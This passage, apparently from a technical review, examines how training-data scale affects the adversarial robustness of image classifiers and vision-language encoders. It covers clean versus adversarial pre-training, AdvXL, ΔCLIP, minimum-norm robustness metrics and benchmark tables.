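The measured benefit depends on the attack. ResNet-152x4 gained 19.4 points under FGSM but only 7.4 under PGD, so much of the FGSM gain came from images on which FGSM's single step failed but PGD's several smaller steps succeeded. This PGD attack was weak, and a stronger one might shrink the remaining gains too.

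### AutoAttack on clean models

Liu and colleagues used that stronger kind of test in ARES-Bench, running AutoAttack on 1,000 ImageNet pictures at a range of perturbation radii. The benchmark includes clean versions of ViT, Swin and ConvNeXt with and without ImageNet-21K pre-training. Pre-training on the larger dataset made ViT and ConvNeXt more robust but Swin less robust. The most robust clean model was ViT-L with ImageNet-21K pre-training.

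Liu and colleagues suggest that ViT benefits because it has few built-in assumptions about images, so a large dataset leads it to learn fewer spurious features. This does not explain why ConvNeXt also improved, since it is a CNN and has more such assumptions than a ViT. The pre-trained models were public releases, so their training recipes may differ from those of the models without extra data.

Swin's result is especially useful because its average accuracy on the benchmark's ten sets of unattacked pictures went the other way:

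| Model | ImageNet-1K only | With ImageNet-21K | Effect on robustness under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 35.8% | 51.9% | Higher |
| ConvNeXt-B | 49.3% | 55.7% | Higher |
| Swin-B | 46.7% | 53.3% | Lower |

So a model can become better at recognising unusual pictures while becoming easier to attack.

### A scaling law from 36 models

The broadest evidence that data helps comes from *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, which covers 36 models with training sets from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. It measures the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified pictures that a model gets wrong after a change, and averages it over six categories:

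- Random changes of hue, saturation, contrast or brightness.
- Semi-transparent circles, diamonds and similar shapes laid over the picture.
- A more varied set of masks made from grids of nested polygons.
- The main object, cut out and pasted onto a black or noisy background.
- ImageNet-C, a set of corruptions such as blur, noise and simulated weather.
- ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, embroidery and other artistic versions of ImageNet objects.

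The success rate falls as the training set grows, and the study fits this line:

$$\text{success rate (\%)} = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10}(\text{training images})$$

The formula gives a success rate of about 36.3% for a training set of 1.2 million images, whose logarithm is 6.08 (55.53 − 3.16 × 6.08). For 22 billion images, the logarithm is 10.34 and the rate is about 22.8%. The rate is 13.5 points lower for a training set 18,000 times as large, or about 3.2 points lower for every tenfold increase.

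Model size has a much steeper line, at 13.4 points per tenfold increase in parameters. The two lines overlap, however, because larger models usually get larger training sets. Across the 36 models, the correlation between data and model size is 0.59, so some of the apparent benefit of data may really come from size. The study therefore also fits both together:

$$\text{success rate (\%)} = 137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10}(\text{training images}) - 12.53\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters})$$

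With model size held constant, a tenfold increase in data lowers the success rate by only 0.46 points. At that rate, going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images would lower it by about 2 points instead of 13.5. The study gives no margin of error for this estimate, so the true effect might be zero or several times larger.

### DINOv2 and the quality of data

DINOv2 shows the effect of model size directly, because all four of its sizes learned from the same 142 million images. These are the averages over the six categories:

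| Encoder | Parameters | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 Small | 23 million | 32.6% |
| DINOv2 Base | 87 million | 22.1% |
| DINOv2 Large | 306 million | 12.6% |
| DINOv2 Giant | 1.14 billion | 10.3% |

The drop from Small to Giant is about 13 points per tenfold increase in parameters, close to the fitted value. Giant has the lowest success rate of all 36 models. SigLIP 2, an image-and-text model of almost the same size, trained on about 155 times as many images but still averages nearly 16%. The study attributes this difference to the careful selection of DINOv2's images, although the two models also differ in how they learned.

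Data quality may also explain why dataset size has so little effect in the combined formula. The largest datasets in the sample come from the web, with varying amounts of filtering. In the study's fitted lines, attack success is more than six points higher for models trained on web-crawled data than for other models at the same dataset size. If the biggest datasets are also less carefully chosen, a comparison across all models will understate how much more images of the same kind would improve robustness.

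Comparisons within a model family point to a larger effect:

| Model family | Training images | Attack success rate | Fall per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 on LAION data | 413 million → 2 billion | 41.9% → 40.2% | 2.5 points |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 on MetaCLIP data | 400 million → 2.5 billion | 27.1% → 24.3% | 3.5 points |
| BEiTv2-B | 1.2 million → 14 million | 25.4% → 20.1% | 5.0 points |

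All three exceed 0.46 points. But three pairs are a small sample, and BEiTv2's gain is uneven. Its success rate fell from 61.1% to 23.9% on objects pasted over continuous noise, stayed almost the same under random colour changes, and rose from 68.7% to 69.0% on one of the hardest masks. More clean data probably helps on these tests, by a few points for each tenfold increase, but a larger model helps more.

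### What these tests leave out

The study calls its tests black-box attacks because they use no information about a model's weights or gradients. Square Attack uses no gradients either, but it repeatedly tries changes to find one that fools a particular model. The study's masks, corruptions and paintings do not adapt to the model. They also have no limit on how much a pixel may change, and many of the changes are obvious to a viewer.

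These pictures still expose real weaknesses. The study covered pictures from ten easy classes with a half-transparent polygon mask. Six volunteers still classified 93.3% of them correctly, compared with 86.5% for DINOv2 Base and only 26.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Someone could use such a mask to try to get a picture past an automatic filter without knowing anything about the filter's network.

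A gradient attack is different because it looks for the worst direction of change for one network. A simple linear model shows how much the direction matters. Suppose the model's score is a weighted sum of d pixel values, with weights w, and that every pixel value moves up or down by ε. If the directions are random, the typical change in the score is

$$\varepsilon\,\|w\|_2 = \varepsilon\sqrt{w_1^2 + \dots + w_d^2}$$

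An attacker who knows the weights can instead make every pixel push the score the same way, which changes it by

$$\varepsilon\,\|w\|_1 = \varepsilon\big(|w_1| + \dots + |w_d|\big)$$

If all the weights in a linear model have the same size, an attacker can change its output √d times as much as random noise of the same size, where d is the number of pixel values. A 224×224 colour picture has 150,528 pixel values, so the ratio is about 388. If it took random noise of 20 pixel levels to change the model's answer, an attacker would need only about a twentieth of one level. The ratio will differ for real networks because they are not linear, but random noise is still a poor guide to the worst case.

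Bhojanapalli and colleagues swapped perturbations between networks and found that a perturbation's direction matters a lot. ResNet-101x1, pre-trained on JFT-300M, classified 82.2% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 8.1% with PGD perturbations made for it, but only to 79.7% with perturbations made for ViT-B/16, although both kinds could change each pixel by up to one grey level.

More training data can help with corruptions and changes of style because a larger collection is likely to contain similar pictures. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* suggests this explains the large gains on ImageNet-R, since web collections already include many drawings and paintings. The attack success rate on ImageNet-R is 8.0% for SigLIP-B, trained on 22 billion web images, and 50.2% for a ViT-B/16 pre-trained on ImageNet-21K. An ordinary collection of photographs is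 much less likely to contain perturbations aimed at the particular network trained on it.

More pre-training data can improve a model's accuracy on some robustness tests and reduce it on others. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that pre-training ViT-B/16 on JFT-300M instead of ImageNet-1K raised accuracy from 52.2% to 67.7% on corrupted images and from 21.9% to 53.0% on ImageNet-R, but lowered it by almost nine points under PGD attacks.

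DINOv2 gives an even sharper contrast. *Beyond Classification* reports these accuracies for DINOv2 Small with a classifier for the objects in the Pascal VOC photographs:

| Change to the picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 94.9% |
| Blur | 94.5% |
| JPEG compression | 94.6% |
| Conversion to greyscale | 94.4% |
| Rotation | 82.6% |
| 50-step PGD, ε = 3/255 | 0.0% |

The Giant model, the strongest of the 36 in the scaling study, did almost as badly in the PGD tests by Pulfer and colleagues. *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO* (2022) likewise finds no significant advantage for DINO, the Giant model's predecessor, over ordinary supervised training.

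The scaling study's law is therefore evidence about visible changes made without using the model's weights. The study's conclusion calls for testing whether the same trends hold under gradient-based attacks.

### Why standard radii hide differences

The clean models DINOv2 and CLIP both score near zero on gradient tests at standard radii. This is a floor effect, because the tests are too hard to measure any difference in robustness between the two models.

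Consider two imaginary models that both classify every clean picture correctly. For model A, half of the pictures survive an attack at a radius of 0.0005, and the share halves again with each further 0.0005. Model B is exactly twice as robust, so its share halves with every 0.001:

| Radius | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 25.0% | 50.0% | 25.0 points |
| 1/255 | 0.4% | 6.6% | 6.2 points |
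| 4/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% | None |

The same pair of models could suggest that data makes a large difference at one radius and none at another. Liu and colleagues found something similar when they compared model sizes. The AutoAttack curves of their clean models were very close together and showed little relation to size, which they attributed to the poor robustness of all these models. Among their adversarially trained models, larger ones were generally more robust.

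Testing at a radius of 0.001 avoids the floor, but the changes are then smaller than one pixel level. A difference between two models at that radius may reveal something about how they learned, but it offers almost no protection against an attacker who can change each pixel by four levels.

### A fairer measurement

A better test would let the radius vary from picture to picture. A minimum-norm attack does this by searching for the smallest perturbation that makes the model wrong. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use such attacks to draw a whole curve of robust accuracy:

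$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \mathbb{I}\big[d(x) > \varepsilon\big]$$

Here d(x) is the size of the smallest successful perturbation found for picture x, and 𝓓 is the set of test pictures. The indicator 𝕀 is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so ρ(ε) is the share of test pictures that the model still classifies correctly under attack at radius ε. If the model misclassifies a picture before any perturbation, its d(x) is zero.

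The median of d(x) is the radius at which the model fails on half of the pictures. It would be 0.0005 for the imaginary model A and 0.001 for model B, which correctly shows that B is twice as robust. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) uses medians to compare attacks, and points out that minimum-norm attacks give a distribution of perturbation sizes, while a fixed-radius attack gives only one percentage.

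A median would also make studies with different radii easier to compare. Scionis and colleagues found that changing the radius moved each of their ten ImageNet models at least two places in an AutoAttack ranking. The full curve is still worth publishing alongside the median, because two curves can cross.

Any attack can miss the smallest perturbation, so d(x) is only an upper limit on its size. Scionis and colleagues reduce this problem by running several attacks and keeping the smallest result for each picture. Clean accuracy also affects the distribution of d(x), since a model that makes fewer mistakes before the attack has fewer zeros. Researchers could compare models on pictures that all of them classify correctly before the attack to find out whether extra data did more than raise clean accuracy.

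This test is practical because Liu and colleagues already search for the smallest successful radius on each picture to draw their curves. They could use those radii to calculate a median for every model in ARES-Bench. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports average smallest perturbations for CIFAR-10. Under ℓ∞, the average was 0.006 for an ordinary network and 0.024 for an adversarially trained one, or about 1.5 and 6 pixel levels. The ordinary network would probably have scored near zero at 8/255, but its average can still be compared with those of other networks. The older DeepFool attack gave larger averages, 0.008 and 0.032, because it more often missed the smallest perturbation.

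Published ImageNet results put rough limits on how much robustness clean data can bring. In the PGD tests by Bhojanapalli and colleagues, no model kept more than 24.7% accuracy under perturbations of one grey level. The median smallest perturbation that caused an error was therefore below one grey level for all 24 models, including those pre-trained on 303 million images. The adversarially trained Swin-B of Liu and colleagues kept 57.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, so its median is above four grey levels, unless a stronger attack would find smaller perturbations.

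## The case that data scale helps when the training is adversarial

Larger datasets help much more when researchers also attack the images during training, whereas pre-training on more clean images alone leaves networks easy to attack. The evidence comes from a 2019 study of CNNs on tiny images and from AdvXL, a 2024 method that extended adversarial training to more than a billion images. AdvXL's largest model reached 71.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255 on ImageNet, where clean models score close to zero. But it was also far bigger than earlier robust models and took far more compute to train. The one AdvXL comparison that changes only the dataset shows a gain of 1.4 points.

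### Why attacks change the value of more data

In the earlier example with two measurements, a network given ordinary training relies mostly on the fragile one, however many images it trains on. Under adversarial training, the best weight for the fragile measurement is zero, because an attacker who can shift both measurements by 0.2 can turn its average from +0.1 to −0.1. More attacked examples therefore help a network learn to rely on the stable measurement.

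Adversarial training also overfits badly, which leaves room for more data to help. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) point out that wide CNNs reach 100% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 training images but only 45.8% on attacked test images. Earlier work had suggested that closing this gap would take many more examples of the target task. Hendrycks and colleagues asked whether images from a different dataset could close it instead.

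### Adversarial pre-training on small pictures

They used Downsampled ImageNet, which has the same 1,000 classes as ImageNet-1K but shrinks every picture to 32×32 pixels. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 adversarially on these pictures, then continued the adversarial training for just five epochs on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The comparison model started from random weights and trained adversarially for 100 epochs on the target dataset alone. These are the results at 8/255:

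| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD-20 | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.0% | 0.0% | 81.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, from random weights | 87.3% | 45.8% | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Adversarial pre-training and fine-tuning | 87.1% | 57.4% | 59.2% | 33.5% |

Robust accuracy rose by 11.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.2 on CIFAR-100, while clean accuracy hardly changed.

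ImageNet contains many of the objects in CIFAR-10, so the gain could have come from seeing more images of those objects. To test this, Hendrycks and colleagues removed 153 related classes from the pre-training data and repeated the experiment with a smaller network. Robust accuracy fell by only 1.04 points, so most of the benefit must come from features that are useful for many kinds of object.

The pre-trained features were already robust before fine-tuning. When Hendrycks and colleagues froze them and trained only the last layer adversarially, the network reached 46.6% on CIFAR-10 and 26.1% on CIFAR-100. Both figures are slightly higher than those for a network trained adversarially from scratch.

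However, pre-training provided substantial robustness only when it used untargeted attacks, which push each picture towards any wrong label. Pre-training with attacks aimed at a particular wrong label, or with no attacks, did not. Shao and colleagues cite this paper in support of their claim about clean pre-training, and the two papers agree on that point. But the main finding of Hendrycks and colleagues is that pre-training helps a great deal when it includes untargeted attacks. They give no figures for the version without attacks, so it is unclear how far it fell short.

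The extra images probably contributed less than the full 11.6 points, because the comparison model was weak by later standards. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) lists the pre-trained network at 54.92% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, and a slightly deeper WideResNet, trained with TRADES and no extra images, at 53.08%. A better training loss can therefore close much of the gap. More data still helps strong methods, and the CIFAR-10 leader on RobustBench, at 73.71%, was trained on 300 million additional synthetic images.

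### How AdvXL makes large datasets affordable

Adversarial training on a billion full-size photographs would normally take too much compute. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, made it feasible by splitting AdvXL's training into a long stage that uses little compute per image and a short stage that uses more.

In the first stage, AdvXL shrinks each picture from 224×224 to 112×112, which leaves a ViT-B/16 with 49 patches instead of 196. The attack takes a single step of size 4/255. In the second stage, the pictures return to full size and the attack takes three steps. Each picture then has four times as many patches and needs about twice as many passes through the network, so it takes roughly eight times as much compute. The second stage still adds little to the total compute because it is so short. AdvXL's largest runs process 5.12 billion samples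 in the first stage and 38.4 million in the second, counting a picture again each time the model trains on it.

Wang, Li and colleagues tested several ways to make the first stage cheaper, using ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-1K. Every model in this table also went through the second stage, and the compute figures are relative to the top row:

| First-stage pictures | Compute | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
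| Full size, 224×224 | 1.00 | 75.5% | 54.5% |
| Shrunk to 160×160 | 0.50 | 74.7% | 53.9% |
| Shrunk to 112×112 | 0.25 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Shrunk to 96×96 | 0.18 | 70.0% | 49.9% |
| Full size, one block of patches kept | 0.25 | 70.6% | 49.3% |
| Full size, random quarter of patches kept | 0.25 | 67.3% | 46.5% |

Shrinking the images to 112×112 lowered robust accuracy by only 2.0 points. Removing three quarters of the patches saved the same amount of compute but lowered robust accuracy by 5.2 or 8.0 points. Shrinking probably did less harm because a smaller image still shows the whole scene.

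The second stage is essential. Without it, the model pre-trained on 112×112 images reached only 39.3% accuracy under PGD-20. Using the same extra compute to extend the first stage instead produced much worse results.

Strong attacks mattered only in the second stage. Using two or three attack steps instead of one in the first stage left robust accuracy within 0.1 points of 52.5%. In the second stage, going from one step to three raised robust accuracy from 50.6% to 52.5% but lowered clean accuracy from 75.0% to 73.0%.

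### Training on captions instead of labels

The two web-scale datasets, LAION-400M and DataComp-1B, have captions but no class labels, so AdvXL uses the frozen text encoder of a CLIP-style model to turn each caption into a vector. The image encoder learns to produce matching vectors from attacked pictures.

For a batch of n pictures, let u_i be the image encoder's vector for attacked picture i, and v_i the text encoder's vector for its caption, both scaled to length one. The loss is

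$$L = -\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/t}}{\sum_{j} e^{u_i\cdot v_j/t}} + \log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/t}}{\sum_{j} e^{u_j\cdot v_i/t}}\right]$$

The first term is small when a picture matches its own caption better than the other captions in the batch, and the second is small when a caption matches its own picture better than the other pictures. The learned number t controls how strongly the loss responds to differences in how well pictures and captions match. For a picture of a fox on a rock, the attack changes the pixels to move the picture's vector away from the fox caption and closer to other captions. The training step then moves it back.

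The size of the text encoder made almost no difference. A ViT-L/16 trained on LAION-400M reached 62.2%, 62.2% and 62.3% accuracy under PGD-20 with the three encoder sizes tested. These runs still depend on some clean pre-training, since the text encoder was trained on ordinary captioned images before AdvXL used it.

### Which results isolate the effect of data

Wang, Li and colleagues then varied the model, the dataset and the length of training. Every model finished with the same 38.4 million full-size samples. Compute is relative to the second row:

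| Model | First-stage data | First-stage samples | Picture size | Compute | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-1K | 256 million | 112×112 | 0.3 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-1K | 256 million | 112×112 | 1.0 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-1K | 256 million | 112×112 | 3.4 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 112×112 | 1.0 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
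| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 112×112 | 2.0 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 84×84 | 4.8 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 112×112 | 5.2 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 84×84 | 23 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

The two ViT-L/16 runs with 256 million samples are the only pair that isolates the effect of the dataset. One made 200 passes through ImageNet-1K, and the other made about 20 through ImageNet-21K. With the same compute, the larger dataset added 1.0 points of clean accuracy and 1.4 points of robust accuracy. The gain may not come entirely from the number of images, because ImageNet-21K also has many more classes, and these finer labels may help a network learn more from each image.

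About half of the robust gain follows from the higher clean accuracy. With ImageNet-1K, 73.1% of the images that the model classified correctly before the attack were still classified correctly after it. At that rate, the higher clean accuracy alone would have added 0.7 points. The other 0.7 points came from an increase in the rate to 74.0%.

The gain is also small enough for chance differences between training runs to matter, and each row reports a single run. The January 2024 preprint had slightly different ImageNet-1K figures, which gave gains of 0.8 and 1.1 points. In those figures, ViT-H/14 was 0.2 points below ViT-L/16 under attack, but in the final version it is 0.2 points above. Differences of a few tenths are therefore not meaningful, but ImageNet-21K helped in both versions.

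The third ViT-L/16 row shows the effect of training length alone. Extending the first stage on ImageNet-21K from 256 to 789 million samples added another 2.2 points of robust accuracy and 1.4 of clean accuracy. Wang, Li and colleagues had found only diminishing gains from longer training on ImageNet-1K, so a larger dataset seems to help both by providing more varied images and by making extra training worthwhile. Wang, Li and colleagues give no figures for the longer ImageNet-1K runs, so it is hard to say how much of the 2.2 points depended on the larger dataset.

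Larger models also seem to need more data. On ImageNet-1K, ViT-H/14 took more than three times as much compute as ViT-L/16 but was only 0.2 points more robust. On ImageNet-21K with the longer schedule, it was 2.2 points more robust.

That second comparison is imperfect because ViT-H/14 trained on smaller pictures, though this probably put it at a disadvantage. An 84×84 picture gives ViT-H/14 only 36 patches, and reducing ViT-B/16 from 49 patches to 36 had lowered its score by 2.6 points in the earlier test. ViT-H/14 also trained with two attack steps instead of one in the first stage, but that change had made almost no difference to ViT-B/16.

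The web-scale runs have the highest scores but are the hardest to interpret. Moving ViT-L/16 from the longer ImageNet-21K run to LAION-400M added 3.9 points, but it also replaced labels with captions and tripled the number of samples. Moving ViT-H/14 from ImageNet-21K to DataComp-1B added 7.7 points, again with captions instead of labels, and used almost five times as much compute. Wang, Li and colleagues saw no sign that the gains were levelling off at 5.12 billion samples. However, no run used that much compute on ImageNet-21K, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement required new images.

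Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that more data in clean pre-training made ViT-B/16 more accurate but easier to attack. In the AdvXL runs, by contrast, every move to a larger dataset raised both clean and robust accuracy. When trained on DataComp-1B, ViT-H/14 still correctly classified 81.9% of the pictures it had gotten right before the attack, compared with 71.8% when trained on ImageNet-1K.

### The 71.0% record

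For their final models, Wang, Li and colleagues added a third stage of 6.4 million samples at 336×336 pixels. They compared these models with earlier ones under AutoAttack, on 5,000 ImageNet pictures. All the models in this table trained only against ℓ∞ attacks:

| Model | Adversarial training data | Clean | ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | ℓ2, ε = 2 | ℓ1, ε = 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | ImageNet-1K | 78.9% | 59.6% | Not reported | Not reported |
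| ConvNeXt-L with convolutional stem | ImageNet-1K | 77.0% | 57.7% | 47.0% | 22.2% |
| The same model, tested at 320×320 | ImageNet-1K | 78.2% | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| AdvXL ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B and ImageNet-1K | 83.9% | 69.8% | 69.8% | 46.0% |
| AdvXL ViT-g/14 | DataComp-1B and ImageNet-1K | 83.9% | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

ViT-g/14 beat the previous best model, the Swin-L of Liu and colleagues, by 11.4 points. With 5,000 images, the 95% confidence interval is about 9.5 to 13.3 points, so chance cannot explain the lead. But ViT-g/14 has a billion parameters, five times as many as Swin-L, and took 12 times as much compute to train, so the record combines the effects of data, model size and compute. Without AdvXL's savings, the same run would have taken another 20 times as much compute.

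Image size has a large effect on accuracy under ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. Both norms limit the total change to an image, so the same radius allows less change per pixel when there are more pixels. Simply testing ConvNeXt-L at 320×320 raised its accuracy by 9.2 points under ℓ2 and 11.6 under ℓ1. The AdvXL model was still 14.2 and 12.9 points more accurate than ConvNeXt-L at that size, so image size explains little of its advantage.

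### Transformers and ConvNeXt at two scales

Wang, Li and colleagues also trained ConvNeXt with the two-stage method. On ImageNet-1K, ConvNeXt-B reached 54.2% accuracy under PGD-20, and ViT-B/16 reached 52.5%. On LAION-400M, ViT-L/16 did better than ConvNeXt-L, at 62.2% to 58.5%. They concluded that ConvNeXt's advantage shrinks with scale, so they chose ViT for their largest models.

This is weak evidence that transformers benefit more from data, because the models changed along with the dataset. The two Base models both have just under 90 million parameters, but at the Large size ViT has about 300 million and ConvNeXt has 198 million.

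The training method may also have favoured ViT. Swin could not use it without architectural changes, because a 112×112 image leaves Swin's last layers with a 3×3 grid, smaller than its 7×7 attention windows. ConvNeXt reduces images to a similarly small grid, and its 7×7 filters would extend well beyond the edges.

An earlier result supports this suspicion. Liu and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt-L only on full-size ImageNet-1K pictures, and it scored 58.5% under AutoAttack. AdvXL's ConvNeXt-L trained on 400 million more pictures but got the same score under PGD-20, a weaker attack. The small first-stage pictures apparently cancelled out whatever ConvNeXt gained from the extra data.

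### Leading ImageNet models without web-scale data

AdvXL is absent from the collection of downloadable models that Croce and colleagues maintain for RobustBench. The full leaderboard has some additional models, but this collection gives a good idea of what researchers have achieved without adversarial training on web-scale data. These are its five most robust ImageNet models at 4/255:

| Model | Architecture | Clean | AutoAttack |
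|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIR | Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| Liu and colleagues | Swin-L | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| MeanSparse | Swin-L | 78.80% | 58.92% |
| MixedNUTS | ConvNeXtV2-L and Swin-L combined | 81.48% | 58.50% |
| Liu and colleagues | ConvNeXt-L | 78.02% | 58.48% |

The five models' scores differ by at most 1.2 points, which is too little to rank them reliably on 5,000 images. All five score more than 11 points below AdvXL's ViT-g/14.

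The leader, *MIMIR*, also uses adversarial pre-training, but combines the attacks with masked image modelling, in which a network learns to reconstruct the hidden parts of a picture. Its experiments use ImageNet-1K and smaller datasets. MIMIR's Swin-L beats the Swin-L of Liu and colleagues, which had no adversarial pre-training, by 0.12 points, or six pictures out of 5,000. Adversarial pre-training may therefore add little for a model of this size unless it also uses new pictures, although the two models' training recipes differ in other ways.

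### Adversarial pre-training of vision-language models

Work on CLIP has mostly avoided adversarial pre-training because ordinary pre-training on web data already takes a lot of compute, and generating attacks often adds five to ten times as much. Researchers usually adversarially fine-tune the image encoder of a trained CLIP model instead. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) calls this more practical than starting from scratch because it takes only a few epochs. The well-known methods TeCoA and FARE fine-tune only on ImageNet-1K images.

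Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, instead attacked the pictures throughout pre-training. Their model, ΔCLIP, trained on DataComp-1B in three stages of increasing picture size and attack strength:

| Picture size | Attack steps | Radius | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112×112 | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
| 224×224 | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million |
| 336×336 | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million |

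A frozen text encoder supplied the targets, as in AdvXL. Wang, Xie and colleagues mixed the original web captions with an equal share of machine-written ones, and trained the model to write captions as well as match them. Training took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips.

They tested ΔCLIP without any training on the target tasks. In this "zero-shot" setting, the model compares a picture with a text description of each class and picks the closest match. These are the accuracies at 4/255 under two of AutoAttack's gradient attacks, with TeCoA and FARE both trained at the same radius:

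| Test set | Original CLIP | TeCoA | FARE | ΔCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 0.0% | 42.5% | 35.4% | 60.0% |
| ImageNet-A | 0.0% | 3.0% | 2.6% | 21.6% |
| ImageNet-R | 0.0% | 41.9% | 40.7% | 81.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | 29.7% | 27.2% | 68.0% |
| Stanford Cars | 0.0% | 8.5% | 12.7% | 88.0% |
| EuroSAT (satellite pictures) | 0.0% | 6.5% | 11.1% | 5.0% |

Each robust accuracy was measured on 1,000 randomly chosen images, so ΔCLIP's 17.5-point lead on ImageNet-1K has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13 to 22 points. Its clean accuracy there was 74.8%, close to the original CLIP's 76.6% at the same image size.

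The lead is much larger on some other datasets, such as Stanford Cars, where the task is to recognise car models. Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned models overfitted to ImageNet, whose pictures are less varied than those on the web. The accuracies on unattacked pictures fit this explanation. On Stanford Cars, TeCoA reached only 37.8% and FARE 63.8%, compared with 77.9% for the original CLIP of the same size and 91.7% for ΔCLIP. EuroSAT is an exception, since ΔCLIP did worse than TeCoA and FARE under attack and worse than the original CLIP on unattacked pictures.

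These results do not isolate the effect of data either. ΔCLIP is larger than the models it is compared with, and it uses larger images, better captions, an extra training task and far more compute. No version of ΔCLIP trained on less data is available for comparison.

*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) introduces AdvFLYP, a method that could help separate these effects. It keeps the usual short adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP but replaces ImageNet with captioned pictures from the web. According to the paper, web captions are often noisy and can distort what the image encoder learns about attacked pictures, so more varied data may also bring new problems.

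ΔCLIP's robustness carries over to a chatbot built on it. When Wang, Xie and colleagues used ΔCLIP as the image encoder for LLaVA-1.5, the chatbot scored 59.6% on VQAv2 questions under attack at 4/255, compared with 31.3% with TeCoA, 30.5% with FARE and 0.3% with the original CLIP. A second round of adversarial training, which attacked the images while teaching the chatbot to follow instructions, raised its VQAv2 score at 8/255 from 41.1% to 52.4%.

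The second round worked only after adversarial pre-training. When Wang, Xie and colleagues applied it to a chatbot with the original CLIP encoder, training failed completely.

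## Whether clean pre-training helps the adversarial training that follows

Adversarial pre-training takes so much compute that most public models have had only clean pre-training. Anyone who needs a robust classifier for a new task therefore usually starts with clean weights and trains them adversarially. Clean weights alone give almost no robustness, but they are a much better starting point than random ones. It is less clear whether a larger clean dataset helps further, and the answer depends partly on how suddenly adversarial training introduces attacks.

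### Random weights and pre-trained weights

Mo and colleagues adversarially trained vision transformers at 8/255 from three starting points: random weights, clean pre-training on ImageNet-1K and clean pre-training on ImageNet-21K. On CIFAR-10, pre-training raised accuracy under AutoAttack by about 16 points on average. The model pre-trained on the much larger ImageNet-21K was slightly less robust than the one pre-trained on ImageNet-1K. Results on Imagenette were similar.

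The model that started from random weights correctly classified only about 30% of its own training images under attack. This is underfitting, the opposite of the overfitting that Hendrycks and colleagues described in wide CNNs. Pre-training helped the transformer mainly by letting it fit the training set.

Mo and colleagues conclude that random weights are an unsuitable starting point for adversarial training of ViTs, even on small datasets. That may be true only of short runs. Their 40 epochs on CIFAR-10 covered about 2 million attacked images, while the XCiT models of Debenedetti and colleagues started from random weights and trained on about 140 million. A ViT has to learn the layout of an image from examples, which is harder when every example is attacked. Clean pre-training lets it learn the layout first.

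Clean pre-training can help even without extra images. When Singh and colleagues started a ViT-S from clean ImageNet-1K weights and trained it adversarially on the same dataset, its robust accuracy was 7.3 points higher than when they started from random weights. If most of the gain comes from learning to recognise objects before adversarial training, ImageNet-1K may already be large enough, which would explain why ImageNet-21K added nothing.

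The choice of target tasks could also have hidden a benefit from the larger dataset. All ten Imagenette classes are in ImageNet-1K, so the pre-trained model has already learned these labels, largely from the same training pictures. The older release of Imagenette keeps the test pictures out of pre-training, but the model still has this advantage, which probably inflates the benefit of pre-training for Imagenette and leaves little room for further improvement from ImageNet-21K.

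Overlap cannot explain the gain on CIFAR-10, whose images come from a different collection. But CIFAR-10 contains common animals and vehicles, which ImageNet-1K covers well. Tasks that ImageNet-1K covers poorly, such as telling aircraft models apart, are a better test of whether more data helps.

### Forty pre-trained models on six small datasets

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* includes several such tasks. It compares 40 pre-trained backbones, which are networks without their final classification layer, on six datasets of aircraft, cars, flowers, pets, land use and general objects. Each has between about 1,000 and 7,000 training pictures. Every backbone went through adversarial fine-tuning at 4/255 with two losses, the standard one of Mądry and colleagues and TRADES, and with three protocols:

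- 50 epochs in which all weights change
- 5 epochs in which all weights change
- 50 epochs in which only the last layer changes

The study measured accuracy on clean and corrupted images and under AutoAttack with three norms (ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1). Across six datasets, this gives 30 accuracies for each combination of backbone and loss. The main ranking uses the Borda score, which adds up a combination's places in the 30 rankings, one for each accuracy. The study also adds up the accuracies themselves, and dividing this sum by 30 gives the average.

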